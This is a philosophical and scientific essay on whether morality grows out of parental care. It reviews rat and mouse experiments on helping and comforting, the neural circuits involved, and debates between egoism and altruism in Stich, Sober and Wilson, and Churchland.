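In rats, familiarity can extend help to a cagemate. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was trapped in a small plastic enclosure with a door the free rat could push open. Other rats faced an empty enclosure or one containing a toy rat, and a further group had an empty enclosure with a cagemate behind a screen. Without training, 23 of the 30 rats with a trapped cagemate learned to open the door reliably over 12 daily sessions, compared with 5 of the 40 others.

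The free rats took about a week to learn to open the companion's enclosure. When a second enclosure held five chocolate chips, rats opened both doors about equally quickly and left an average of one and a half chips for the companion. This behavior doesn't establish whether they acted for the companion's sake or to relieve their own distress.

The same laboratory then varied which rat was trapped, using male white rats as the helpers (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014, *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*). Ten of 12 helpers freed strangers of their own strain, about the same proportion as freed their cagemates. Only 4 of 16 helpers freed strangers from a black-and-white strain. But after white rats had each shared a cage with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, 8 of 12 freed black-and-white rats they had never met.

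The rats could still have been born with a preference for their own strain, which experience then broadened. To test this, the researchers had black-and-white mothers raise white pups from birth. As adults, 5 of 8 fostered rats freed black-and-white strangers, but only 1 of 8 freed white strangers. That rat was the only one that had been with another white pup after its eyes opened. The fostered rats were more anxious than others, which might have made them slower to help but cannot explain why they helped one strain and not the other. But the groups were small and included no females.

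Rats learn which kinds of rat to help, and then help strangers of those kinds. Hamilton's rule can explain why such learning evolved, since wild rats grow up mostly among relatives. But the kinds of rat that a laboratory rat learns to help may have little to do with its own genes.

The link to parental care is more speculative. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues argued in 2011 that helping evolved in the context of caring for young, and the primatologist Frans de Waal suggested something similar. According to National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, de Waal thought this might explain why females seemed more ready to help. All six females in the 2011 experiment learned to open the door, compared with about 70% of the males. If females were only as likely as males to learn, all six would still do so about one time in eight. The females also opened the door faster, which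 is somewhat better evidence. Neither result shows whether the rats used the brain circuits that mothers use with pups.

### Comforting adults with neurons for parenting

Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and their colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested this directly in mice and published the results in Nature in March 2026. They measured allogrooming, the grooming of another animal, which mice do more when a companion has been stressed. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers* reports that mice that spent more time looking after pups also spent more time grooming stressed adults. Differences in general sociability or self-directed behaviour did not account for the relationship.

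This correlation could come from a trait that affects both behaviours, such as calmness, so the team studied the MPOA, the hypothalamic region that mice need for parenting. Neurons there became active when a mouse met a stressed adult. Raising or lowering activity in the region changed how much the mouse groomed the adult.

The most informative experiments used activity-dependent labelling. Researchers engineer neurons so that those active during a chosen period acquire a gene, which later allows the researchers to silence only those neurons. When Sun and colleagues silenced the MPOA neurons that had been active during parenting, the mice groomed stressed adults less. When they instead silenced the neurons that had been active while mice comforted adults, the mice groomed pups less. A pathway from the MPOA to the VTA controlled both behaviours, and dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens during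 both.

This is the best evidence so far for premise 4. It is stronger than evidence of activity in the same region, which misled researchers about rejection and physical pain, because interfering with neurons identified in one kind of care disrupted the other. But the abstract describes the two sets of neurons only as "partially overlapping", and how much that matters depends on how large the overlap is and what the shared neurons do.

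Some overlap is to be expected in a small region that serves several kinds of social behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that even parenting and mating share a minority of their active MPOA cells. If comforting and parenting shared no more than that, comforting would be no closer to parenting than mating is. The silencing experiments show that the shared cells matter, but silencing them would have an effect even if they were a minority.

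It is also unclear what the shared neurons do. Silencing the comforting neurons made mice groom pups less, but mothers also retrieve pups, build nests and crouch over their young. Grooming is the only obvious action that comforting and parenting share, so the neurons might help a mouse groom any other animal without making it care about that animal's condition.

The involvement of the VTA is evidence against the interpretation that the shared neurons only control grooming movements, because the galanin neurons' fibres to the VTA affect how hard a mouse works to reach pups, not how it grooms them. But the pathway contains more than one kind of cell, and *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* describes one group within it as specifically activated by interactions with pups. Researchers could settle the question by silencing the comforting neurons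 and testing whether a mouse still climbs a barrier to fetch a pup. If it gave up, the shared neurons would do more than control grooming movements.

Suppose they do contribute to a motive for care. Three histories could have produced that result:

- Parental neurons came to respond to distressed adults as well as to pups, as premise 4 proposes.
- Mammals had a general system for tending other animals from the start, and parenting was only its most common use.
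- Comforting evolved from something else, such as grooming for parasites, and later became connected to the parental circuit because that circuit already made contact with others rewarding.

The distribution of care among mammals counts against a general system. All mammalian mothers nurse their young, but biologists have documented adults being comforted in far fewer species, so parental care is probably much older. This doesn't show whether care for adults descended from parenting or became connected to it later. It would be more useful to compare prairie voles, which groom distressed partners, with a related vole species that does not. If the MPOA neurons that respond to distressed adults in prairie voles had the same developmental origin and gene activity as the pup-care neurons in both species, descent from parenting would be the better explanation.

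UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* calls the findings the first direct neural evidence for the evolutionary hypothesis. The evidence is direct only for living mice and indirect for their ancestors. The paper's own wording, that systems for offspring care "may have provided a scaffold" for helping adults, is about right.

### A different route through the amygdala

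Seven months later, *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced comforting to a pathway that begins elsewhere in the brain. The researchers injected mice with melittin, a painful component of bee venom, in the back of the neck, where the mice could not easily lick themselves. Cagemates groomed the injured mouse and licked the injury, and licking made up 28% of this care. They did less of both when the injection included a local anaesthetic, so they were responding to signs of pain and not just to the injection.

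The pathway starts with vasopressin neurons in the paraventricular nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that helps control the body's response to stress. These neurons release vasopressin in the central amygdala, where it acts on cells that carry the V1a receptor. Those cells send fibres to the VTA. Destroying the vasopressin neurons or the amygdala cells reduced comforting. Activating the amygdala cells with light made mice groom even a healthy cagemate, but the mice licked the injection site only if the cagemate was in pain. The signal therefore seems to start the behaviour, which the mouse then directs using information about the injury.

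Stress drives mice to comfort injured cagemates. Mice that could see, hear and smell an injured cagemate through a divider, but not touch it, had more of the stress hormone corticosterone than mice that could reach it. A drug that blocks part of the stress response made mice comfort cagemates less. Stimulating the last stage of the pathway kept corticosterone low even in mice behind the divider, and mice chose to spend time where they received the stimulation.

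This complicates premise 4. The paraventricular nucleus and the amygdala help a mouse deal with danger to itself, and Geng and colleagues suggest that distress caught from a companion uses the same regions. Comforting could then have grown out of self-care, with little contribution from parenting. However, the experiments involved adult cagemates, so they don't show whether the same neurons also take part in looking after pups. If they do, the pathway might have first supported care for pups and later extended to adults.

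The two pathways are compatible. Both reach the VTA, and a mouse might need one set of neurons to register a companion's distress and another to make tending it rewarding. A third route may exist. *An oxytocin-gated circuit from the hypothalamus silences olfactory tubercle neurons* traces the grooming of distressed, anaesthetised mice to oxytocin acting in a region that processes smell. Yet in Geng and colleagues' experiments, mice unable to make oxytocin comforted injured cagemates normally, whereas mice without the V1a receptor did not. Which peptide matters may depend on what is wrong with the other mouse.

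In *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the work, Fadok (2026) asks whether the vasopressin pathway is specific to care or turns many kinds of social excitement into friendly contact. Most of the experiments used males, and every injured mouse was a cagemate. Stimulation made mice groom healthy companions, which fits the broader interpretation. Testing mice with strangers and after other kinds of excitement would help decide between the two.

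Experience shapes comforting in mice, as it shapes helping in rats. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, mice that had lived alone since weaning were still interested in company and sniffed stressed companions as much as other mice did, but they did not groom stressed companions more than unstressed ones. Genes may supply the circuits for comforting, but mice seem to need early companionship to use them.

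### Love for a mate

Prairie voles show that mammals can bond with mates, but few mammal species do so, and humans are not descended from voles. Felesina and Bode (2026) argue in *Romantic love as regulatory co-option of maternal-bonding circuitry* that romantic love in humans reuses the genes and circuits with which mothers bond with infants. They mean the intense early state of love, which typically lasts one to two years, not the calmer affection of a long marriage.

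They propose that evolution changed when and where the brain uses existing genes. Stretches of DNA called enhancers control a gene's activity, and one gene can have several, each responding to different hormones or working in different cells. A mutation in one enhancer could increase the number of oxytocin receptors in circuits that respond to a partner, without changing the receptor itself or much affecting a mother's response to her baby. Churchland suggested that small changes in the distribution of receptors might be enough, and this proposal describes how a mutation could produce them.

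Most of the evidence is that maternal and romantic love resemble each other. New mothers and new lovers both think about one individual obsessively, idealise that individual, want to be close, and sometimes use baby talk. Brain imaging suggests that both states involve reward regions, but the only meta-analysis to compare them directly found shared activity in the VTA alone, and that result was not significant after a strict statistical correction. The romantic love studies it included also relied heavily on people in long relationships, most of whom were past the state Felesina and Bode want to explain.

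Felesina and Bode acknowledge these gaps and say what would count against their account. If maternal bonding and romantic love share a genetic basis, genetic variants that strengthen one should tend to strengthen the other. That result would support the account only weakly, since genes for general sociability could also produce it. A better test compares romantic love with close friendship. If brain activity in romantic love is no more similar to a mother's response to her infant than to a person's response to an equally close friend, the maternal-origin account loses its main advantage.

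A competing proposal derives human pair bonds from lasting same-sex friendships among ancestral apes. Felesina and Bode regard it as compatible with their own because it explains the bond between partners, not the state of being in love. But it reverses the order in premise 4, at least for humans, by putting companions before mates. Felesina and Bode's tentative dating also suggests this order, since they place the origin of romantic love no later than *Homo erectus*, about two million years ago, and offer no evidence that it is much older. Churchland's own examples of macaques and baboons suggest that love between mates probably did not have to evolve before primate friendship, so care for offspring may have extended to mates and to companions separately.

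### Why care for those who are not kin

Hamilton's rule in its narrow form does not explain friendship. If relatedness is zero, *rb* is zero too, so under the rule selection does not favor help that lowers the helper's own fitness. Care for unrelated companions must therefore either be a by-product of relying on a cue for kin, as it may be in laboratory rats, or bring the helper something in return.

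Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that the return could be a later favour. Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, cite some support from experiments in which a monkey was more likely to help another if that monkey had groomed it first. In a review they draw on, animals returned help in about 73% of studies of grooming and support, compared with 38% of token-exchange experiments. There were so few studies that the difference could easily be due to chance.

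Reciprocity, unlike offspring care, explains why help is conditional. A mother cares for her newborn even though it cannot repay her. But friends need some protection against a partner who only takes, and van Schaik and colleagues find that animals usually avoid such a partner and choose another. When two animals must pull a rope together to get food, one sometimes threatens the other for not pulling.

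Strict exchange explains other observations less well. When wild chimpanzees groom with a friend, their oxytocin rises regardless of which one does the grooming or for how long. It does not rise when they groom with a chimpanzee they have no bond with. This looks more like attachment than exchange. Experience also affects comforting in ways that parenting does not obviously explain. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* found that being comforted, which can influence how a mouse later grooms others, was associated with more activity in a touch-processing part of the thalamus, but not in the MPOA.

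Interdependence gives an animal a reason to help without waiting for repayment. If two baboons defend each other in fights, each loses an ally when the other is hurt. Help is then worth its cost when

*sb > c*

where *s* is the helper's stake in the partner, the share of the partner's benefit that comes back to the helper. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's, but *s* depends on how the two animals live and can be high between animals that share no recent ancestor. If a rescue is worth 10 units to a partner and costs the rescuer 2, it pays whenever the stake is above 0.2.

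The psychologist Michael Tomasello applies this idea to human evolution. In his interdependence hypothesis, early humans came to depend on foraging together, so each had a stake in their partners' welfare and a reason to judge whether they did their share. Unlike offspring care, this interdependence explains why people care about unrelated members of their group and expect them to contribute. The hypothesis is harder to test than reciprocity in monkeys because those early partnerships disappeared long ago.

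Reciprocity and interdependence need not conflict with premise 4. They explain why selection favoured helping non-kin, whereas premise 4 is about which brain systems selection modified to produce that help. Van Schaik and colleagues combine the two kinds of explanation, arguing that the mechanisms of parental care came to serve bonds with kin, then with unrelated partners, and that interdependence made those bonds worth keeping. Grooming may have been part of the transition, since touch between adults releases oxytocin, as touch between parent and infant does.

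Cooperative breeding, in which animals other than the parents help to raise young, is a harder problem for a simple account based on mothers. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued that human mothers could not have raised such slow-growing children alone, and that shared care made people unusually attentive to one another. Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik have made a related argument from studies of other primates. In most species tested, animals rarely offer food to others without being asked, but cooperative breeders such as marmosets do make such offers. Chimpanzees seldom do, even though chimpanzee mothers are devoted to their young for years, so maternal devotion is evidently not enough to make a species generous.

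Shared care might still have worked by widening the parental circuit. Shinozuka and colleagues damaged the MPOA in marmoset helpers and made them less tolerant of infants, so helpers and parents seem to use some of the same circuitry. On this view, cooperative breeding adds a step that Churchland's account omits, in which animals first come to care for young that are not their own. Researchers have yet to show that marmosets also use this circuit when they offer food to adults.

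Van Schaik and colleagues make a prediction that could help distinguish their account from the alternatives. If care for adults reuses care for infants, animals should help adults mainly with actions that their species already uses on its young, and species with a wider range of infant care should help adults in more ways. Marmosets, which feed one another's infants and share food with adults, fit the prediction, and so do mice, which lick their pups and groom stressed companions. Rats that open a door for a trapped companion fit it less well, because they have to learn an action that no mother rat performs for her pups. If those rats rely on the parental circuit at all, it can supply only the motive to help.

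## Whether such care is for the other's sake

Churchland calls a mother rat's care altruism because the mother bears a cost to benefit her pups. But she also says that the mother feels pain when her pups are cold, hungry or threatened, and a critic can turn this explanation against her:

1. Evolution produced maternal care by making a pup's distress painful to its mother.
2. So when the mother helps the pup, she is acting to end her own pain.
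3. Acting to end one's own pain is acting from self-interest.
4. Her care for the pup is therefore self-interest in disguise.

If the argument is sound, it also applies to any care for mates and companions that developed from care for offspring. Churchland would then be wrong to list a "thoroughly selfish nature" among the myths about morality. She insists that the love is real, but real love can still move people to seek their own relief.

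The weak step is from 1 to 2, because it confuses a motive's origin and mechanism with its aim. Suppose a smoke alarm wakes a woman at night. The unpleasant noise gets her out of bed, but she is trying to put out the fire. If she only wanted quiet, she would take out the battery. Likewise, a pup's cry might move its mother by hurting her, while her aim is to keep the pup safe. Since premise 1 describes the origin and mechanism of her motive, premise 2, which is about her aim, needs separate evidence.

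Philosophers usually discuss aims in terms of desires. In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich (2006) calls a desire instrumental if a person has it because she thinks satisfying it will help satisfy another desire, and ultimate if she wants its object for its own sake. (This sense of "ultimate" is unrelated to biologists' ultimate explanations.) Psychological egoism is the view that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Hedonism, its most influential form, is the view that the only ultimate desires are for pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Psychological altruism is the view that some ultimate desires are for the well-being of others.

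### Sober and Wilson's argument from parental care

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that natural selection is unlikely to have given people purely egoistic motives. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, explains why they turned to evolution. They thought that social psychology could not prove the altruist's case, because an egoist can always explain a helpful act by some psychological benefit to the helper. Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

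1. Human children need years of care, so selection helped to shape whatever makes parents provide it.
2. In humans, desires do much of this work, including the desire that one's child should do well.
3. That desire could be ultimate, or it could serve the parent's own pleasure and freedom from pain, or parents could have motives of both kinds.
4. Selection favours a design that is available in the ancestral population, works reliably and uses little energy.
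5. The designs are about equally available and efficient, but one that includes an ultimate desire for the child's welfare is more reliable.
6. Selection therefore probably gave parents such a desire, perhaps alongside hedonistic ones.

Sober and Wilson support the claim about reliability in several ways, most of which Stich finds unconvincing. They point out that a hedonistic parent will help only if believing her child is in trouble causes her pain, which may not always happen. The pain must also be strong enough to outweigh competing pleasures, such as eating chocolate ice cream. Stich replies that fear poses the same engineering problems, yet natural selection solved them. For example, the sight of a tiger has to frighten a person much more than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Sober and Wilson add that a parent with both altruistic and hedonistic motives has a backup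 if one fails. But backups have drawbacks, and Stich notes that natural selection often doesn't produce them, as with the human heart.

Their best argument is about learning. A hedonistic parent helps because she believes helping will make her feel better. Suppose she gets up night after night for a baby who keeps crying, and feels worse each time. If she learns from experience, she should give up that belief, and her desire to help should fade with it. A parent who wants the baby to be well for its own sake doesn't depend on that belief, so her desire to help should not fade for this reason.

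Stich takes this argument seriously but thinks a hedonist can answer it. Some mental states, which he calls sub-doxastic, work like beliefs but hardly respond to evidence. For example, a speaker's mistaken opinions about the grammar of her language may not affect the rules her brain uses to produce sentences. "If I don't help my child, I will feel bad" could also be sub-doxastic. A hedonistic parent would then keep wanting to help however often the expected relief failed to come, and would be as reliable as an altruistic one. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled out the possibility that parents are egoists.

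His reply succeeds against the argument from reliability, and Churchland's account creates a further problem for Sober and Wilson. They saw no reason why altruistic desires would have been less available to selection than hedonistic ones. But if maternal care began as a change to circuits for pain and pleasure, early mammals already had much of what a hedonistic parent needs. An ultimate desire for another animal's welfare might have required something new.

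The philosopher Armin Schulz has argued since 2011 that selection can favour psychological altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how he and Gualtiero Piccinini later reassessed what evolution can contribute to the debate. They classify a desire for another's well-being by its origin as well as its content. They call the altruism "non-classical" if the desire came from a mechanism that selection favoured only because it increased the individual's own reproductive success, or if someone acquired the desire because it brought her rewards. "Classical" altruism comes from mechanisms that evolved despite lowering the individual's own fitness, or from accidents.

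By these definitions, a mother's concern for her child would probably be non-classical, since caring for offspring normally increases the number of her descendants. Piccinini and Schulz still count it as altruism, which seems right, because the desire's selfish origin does not change what the desire is for. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2016) argues that even if such altruism exists, it may have no purely evolutionary explanation.

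### A pill for the parent's distress

A thought experiment separates the parent's relief from the child's safety. A girl is trapped in a flooded house. Her father can wade in to get her, or swallow a free, harmless pill that he knows will permanently remove his distress, including any later grief or guilt, but leave her where she is. If he wants only relief, he should take the pill, because the water is cold and dangerous, but the pill won't give him what he wants if he wants his daughter to be safe.

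Most parents would presumably refuse the pill, which is a serious problem for simple hedonism. An egoist could say that the thought of taking it horrifies the father, and that he refuses in order to end the horror. But then the father is choosing the future in which his daughter is safe, not the one in which he expects to feel best, and the horror is part of what makes him choose it. The egoist could also have explained the opposite choice by some feeling at the moment of decision, so this version of egoism predicts very little.

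The pill would affect a parent's motive differently under the two forms of hedonism that Stich describes. Under current pain hedonism, a parent helps to end distress he already feels, so the pill would remove his motive along with his distress. Under future pain hedonism, he helps because he expects to feel bad if he doesn't. If that expectation is sub-doxastic, knowing that the pill works will not change it, and he will still want to help after taking the pill. Stich would call this desire instrumental. But a father who wades in knowing that he would feel fine if he stayed out is not self-interested in any sense that should worry Churchland.

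The father's choice before taking the pill is also evidence of what he wants. If his concern depends on distress, he might refuse the pill because he knows that, once calm, he would leave his daughter in the water. His refusal would show that he wants her saved, while his inaction under the drug would show only that this desire needs distress to move him.

*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues, 2016) came close to testing what happens after the pill. The researchers gave male rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, before each of 12 daily sessions with a trapped cagemate. Rats on the higher dose opened the door on an average of 1.0 day, compared with 4.0 days for rats injected with salt water and 5.7 for rats given no injection. The drug had not made them too sleepy or clumsy to open it, since other rats on the same dose opened an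 enclosure containing chocolate on an average of 5.0 days. A drug that blocks part of the body's stress response but does not enter the brain had little effect on helping.

These results suggest that rats help only when they have some emotional response to a companion's trouble. However, midazolam can also reduce oxytocin signalling, so it may have made the rats less responsive to other rats in general. The experiment also could not show what the undrugged rats were trying to achieve, because it did not let them choose between taking the drug and opening the door.

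A further result fits poorly with the idea that helping is just a way to relieve distress. Before training, the researchers taped the door shut and measured how much the stress hormone corticosterone rose in free rats that could see a trapped cagemate. If the idea were right, the most stressed rats would have had the most to gain by opening the door, but they were the slowest to open it in later sessions. Differences in the hormone response accounted for about half of the variation in speed. High stress may have made it harder for these rats to learn, so the result is not evidence of altruism either.

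### Separating help from company

Another possible reward for freeing a companion is its company. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, removed most of this reward by dividing the arena with a clear, perforated wall. When the free rat opened the door, the trapped rat came out on the other side of the wall. The free rat had 40 minutes in each of 12 daily sessions to open the door before an experimenter opened it halfway.

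Five of eight male rats learned to free a cagemate and four of eight learned to free a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, but none of eight learned to open an empty enclosure. In a larger group that included females, 31 of 56 (about 55%) learned to free the trapped rat, somewhat below the roughly 70% in the original test. Company may therefore be part of the reason rats help, but it cannot be the whole reason. Opening the door increased the distance between the two rats, yet the more often a rat had opened it, the more likely it was to open it again.

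The results for strangers also suggest another reason why most rats in the earlier experiments did not free strangers of an unfamiliar strain. Those experiments had no dividing wall, so the rats may have been reluctant to meet the stranger rather than indifferent to its being trapped.

Ruzal and colleagues also found that, in the divided arena, the nucleus accumbens was no more active in rats with a trapped companion than in undisturbed rats. In other rats, the researchers silenced neurons in this region with a drug that acts only on cells engineered to respond to it. Seven rats that had already learned to open the door kept doing so. Five of eight rats given the drug on three early days of training also learned, although they sniffed and followed the released rat less while on the drug.

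This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the accumbens contributes more to the reward of company than to helping. The silencing experiments used an undivided arena, and the rats that were still learning had most of their sessions without the drug. In one group, activity in part of the accumbens was also higher in rats that helped more. Dopamine does rise in this region when mice care for pups and when they comfort adults, so freeing a trapped companion may rely less on the parental reward pathway than comforting does.

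Ruzal and colleagues take their findings as support for the idea that rats intend to improve the trapped rat's well-being. The experiment does not establish this, because it removed the reward of company but not the free rat's relief from its companion's distress. Opening the door moves the distressed animal further away and probably stops its distress signals. Researchers could test whether relief is the motive by giving the free rat an easy escape, as the psychologist Daniel Batson did for people in his experiments on empathy. If the rat could retreat to a chamber where it could not see, hear or smell its companion, but came back to open the door, relief would be a much less plausible explanation.

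### What mice intend when they pull a tongue

Researchers disagree even more about intention in a case that looks like first aid. W. Sun and colleagues reported in Science in 2025 that mice licked unconscious cagemates around the face, bit at their mouths and pulled out their tongues. The team interpreted this as an attempt to rescue the cagemate by clearing its airway.

Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, argues that the mice may have been responding to posture. The unconscious mice lay on their backs, as did dead mice, which drew a similar response. Sleeping mice lay on their bellies, and other mice mostly left them alone. Mice rarely lie on their backs, and they often groom and sniff one another's faces, so an exposed, open mouth on an animal that does not resist might be enough to prompt licking and pulling. The video analysis also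 counted time in contact with the face as grooming, because the cameras could not detect licking.

The objection about posture is strong, and researchers could test it by placing unconscious mice on their bellies and sleeping mice on their backs. Arakawa's other main argument is weaker. He says that anyone who credits mice with a wish to rescue must also credit them with a wish to murder when they eat other mice. But an animal may have an aim in one kind of behaviour and not in another. Researchers could learn more by checking whether a mouse stops once its companion can breathe freely, and whether it tries something else if pulling the tongue fails.

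If the mouse did neither, that still would not show that it was acting for its own relief. Bishop Joseph Butler pointed out in 1726 that the desire for revenge is neither self-interested nor a desire for another's well-being. A mouse might likewise just be disposed to lick an open mouth, and a mother rat to put a stray pup back in the nest, without regard to how either animal will feel afterwards. Current pain hedonism requires quite a sophisticated parent, who knows that she feels bad, knows why, and believes that helping will stop it. So the critic who says that a mother rat acts to relieve herself needs evidence about her mind just as much as someone who says that she acts for the pup.

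### If the self widens

Churchland's phrase "me and mine" suggests another reply to the critic. If a mother's sense of self has widened to include her pup, she may have no separate self-interest for her care to disguise.

If a mother's self literally widened to include her pup, her care for it would be like care for her own leg, which nobody calls altruism. But this would not help the critic much, because the critic's argument requires that she care about the pup's condition only because of how it makes her feel. Someone whose leg is trapped under a rock wants it freed, and a painkiller does not satisfy that desire. The mother would likewise want the pup to be safe, not only to feel better herself.

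In her 2016 address, Churchland does not take the phrase literally. "My brain knows these others are not me", she says, adding that attachment to them motivates her to make sacrifices for their benefit. Here, "mine" explains whom she cares about, not what she wants for them. A father may rescue his own daughter before a stranger's because she is his, but his aim is for her to live.

The distinction between self-interest and altruism therefore still applies, most clearly when food is so scarce that a mother can save herself only by abandoning her litter.

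## Caring, norms and moral concern

A human mother who runs out of food can steal a loaf from a shop for her child, a choice that no mouse faces. Onlookers wouldn't doubt that she cares about the child, but they might well disagree about whether she did wrong. One might think a hungry child matters more than a loaf, while another might say she should have asked first. She may be torn herself, and go back a month later to pay.

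How people judge a theft depends partly on the victim. Many would excuse a mother for stealing a loaf from a supermarket to feed her hungry child, but few would if she took it from a neighbour whose own child was hungrier. Her care for her child is just as strong in both cases, so it cannot explain why the second theft is worse.

In a review of *Braintrust*, Al-Saleh distinguishes three reactions to seeing a neighbour beat his wife. A person may feel sorry for the woman and angry with the man, feel an urge to help her, or think that what he is doing is wrong. Pity and the urge to help are forms of caring, but moral concern also requires the judgement that the act is wrong. Premise 5 is meant to explain where that judgement comes from.

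### The four processes

Churchland holds that ethics depends on four interlocking brain processes: caring, learning local practices, recognising other people's psychological states, and solving problems in a social setting. People learn local practices through imitation, trial and error, analogy, reward and punishment. She thinks other animals have these abilities too, but that they probably developed further in humans because the prefrontal cortex expanded.

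All four affect what the mother does. Because she cares about her child, she cannot ignore its hunger. She has learned that shops expect payment and that neighbours sometimes lend food. She can guess that the shopkeeper would be angry about a theft but might respond kindly to a request. Putting these together, she may think of offering to sweep the shop in exchange for the loaf, which would feed the child without wronging anyone.

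Churchland calls this kind of thinking constraint satisfaction. Many considerations, each with its own weight, combine to produce a suitable solution, though not necessarily the best one. The introduction to *Braintrust* (on Perlego) gives the example of hungry wolves choosing a caribou. A newborn is the safer target, but a lame adult would provide more food, and the pack also has to consider the river and where other wolves are waiting. Churchland hypothesizes that animals deal with one another using mostly the same brain mechanisms that they use to find food and avoid danger.

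Churchland also thinks people can usually manage without general moral rules. *In Brain We Trust* (Bregant, 2012) recounts her example of someone who sees deer about to eat an absent neighbour's young cherry trees. He chases the deer away and mends the fence because he knows what the neighbour would want, without consulting a rule such as "Always help neighbours". In her view, people compare a new case with ones they remember and respond in a similar way.

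Little neuroscience supports this so far. Churchland admits that nobody yet knows how neurons carry out constraint satisfaction, and in 2019 she said, "I don't know what reasoning is." Bregant reports that she cites evidence that the same area of the prefrontal cortex is active whether people see an action as moral or as merely social. But as the scans of pain and rejection showed, two experiences can activate the same region in quite different patterns. "Social problem-solving" is a name for an ability that morality requires, but it doesn't yet explain how that ability works.

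### How approval becomes conscience

More is known about learning from reward and punishment. Suppose a small girl grabs a toy from another child and her father frowns. A simple rule from learning theory describes how her feelings about grabbing might change:

*new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)*

The value is how good or bad she expects the action to be, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast she learns. If the value of grabbing starts at 0, her father's disapproval counts as −10 and α is 0.3, the value falls to −3 after the first frown, −5.1 after the second and about −6.6 after the third. She now feels uneasy at the thought of grabbing. In Churchland's account, attachment makes this learning effective. If her father's disapproval hardly bothered her and counted as only −1, three frowns would lower the value to about −0.66.

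As Bregant describes Churchland's view, conscience involves imagination as well as this learning. The "inner voice" is the brain imagining what would happen if the person acted. This explains why consciences differ between people, and why one person's conscience can support conflicting choices. In the Undark interview *On Neuroscience and Morality*, Churchland says that temperament also matters, since some people are more anxious or more willing to take risks than others.

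*Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* (FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner, 2018) supports part of this account. It reviews research on fairness, altruism, trust and cooperation, much of it using economic games. Following these norms involves brain regions that process reward, whereas breaking them activates regions that deal with self-control and with conflict between options. FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that people probably learn moral norms by reinforcement. But someone who shares money only to protect their reputation may also find sharing rewarding and cheating stressful, so these findings cannot distinguish conscience from prudence.

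Psychopaths also seem to fit the account. Churchland told Undark that about 1% of people lack guilt, shame and remorse, and that they also cannot form strong attachments. A person attached to nobody has little reason to mind disapproval, so he would learn little from it. However, a weak response to all kinds of punishment might cause both problems, and Churchland says brain scans show no consistent differences in particular areas that could help decide between the two explanations.

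It is harder to explain why conscience works when nobody is watching. If nobody frowns when the girl grabs toys unseen, the learning rule implies that she will come to expect a bad outcome only when an adult is present. She would learn to avoid getting caught without learning that grabbing is wrong. Churchland says that dogs feel a kind of guilt, because a dog caught misbehaving lowers its head and skulks away. But a dog that skulks only when caught may just be responding to its owner's anger.

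If the girl cares about the other child and is upset by the crying, grabbing has a bad outcome for her even when no adult is there to disapprove. Her own unease may also count as a bad outcome, which would slow the unlearning. So caring may contribute to conscience directly, as well as by making approval matter. Caring works less well when the victim is out of sight, as with a shopkeeper who never notices that a loaf is missing. To feel bad about that theft, a person has to imagine the victim or accept a norm against stealing.

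Learning from approval also puts few limits on what people come to think is wrong. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, people can attach moral importance to issues such as abortion, animals such as an octopus, or even an antique sculpture, and information about what others usually do strongly affects how moral an action seems. A reviewer of *Conscience* quoted on Book Marks notes that Churchland herself admits that a morality based on the pleasure of approval and the pain of shame is vulnerable.

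Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* shows how such learning can go badly wrong. Huck has grown up among people who approve of slavery, and his conscience torments him for helping Jim, an enslaved man, to escape. He does the right thing despite his mistaken conscience because he cares about Jim as a friend. The mother's care, however, leads her to steal, and her conscience may lead her to go back and pay, so neither care nor learned norms can be relied on to correct the other.

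### Whether care is already moral

Van Schaik and colleagues think that parental care was moral from the beginning. They define minimal morality as feeling obliged to act, and minimal normativity as judging others' behaviour against some standard. Parents feel a pull towards their young even when the young are out of sight, as when a bird has to return to the nest after finding food. Parents and offspring also have expectations of each other. Young animals throw tantrums during weaning, when a parent gives less than they want.

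Marmosets adjust their care to what the young can do for themselves. Adults kept offering food to older offspring when it was in a puzzle the young could not solve, but stopped sharing the same food when it was easy to reach, even though the young were still begging. Van Schaik and colleagues take this as evidence that the adults have a flexible standard for how much help an infant should get.

This proposal makes the step from caring to morality quite small, but largely by definition. Van Schaik and colleagues treat "obligation" as the human description of what appears in animals as motivation. A marmoset strongly motivated to share therefore counts as minimally moral, whether or not it feels that it ought to share. In people, the difference between obligation and motivation shows when they conflict. An exhausted father may get up for a crying baby because he thinks he should, although he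 wants to stay in bed. The marmoset experiments do not show whether marmosets ever feel such a conflict.

Van Schaik and colleagues' own evidence also shows that animals seldom judge matters that do not concern them. When a male tries to kill an infant, most of the group usually responds with alarm and aggression. But they know of no reports of group members reacting when a female abuses an infant, or when an animal fails to help a friend that has just groomed it. Interfering is risky and the whole group would benefit from better behaviour, so each animal does better by letting others interfere. Minimal normativity could explain the shopkeeper's anger at the mother, but not the disagreement among onlookers who had lost nothing.

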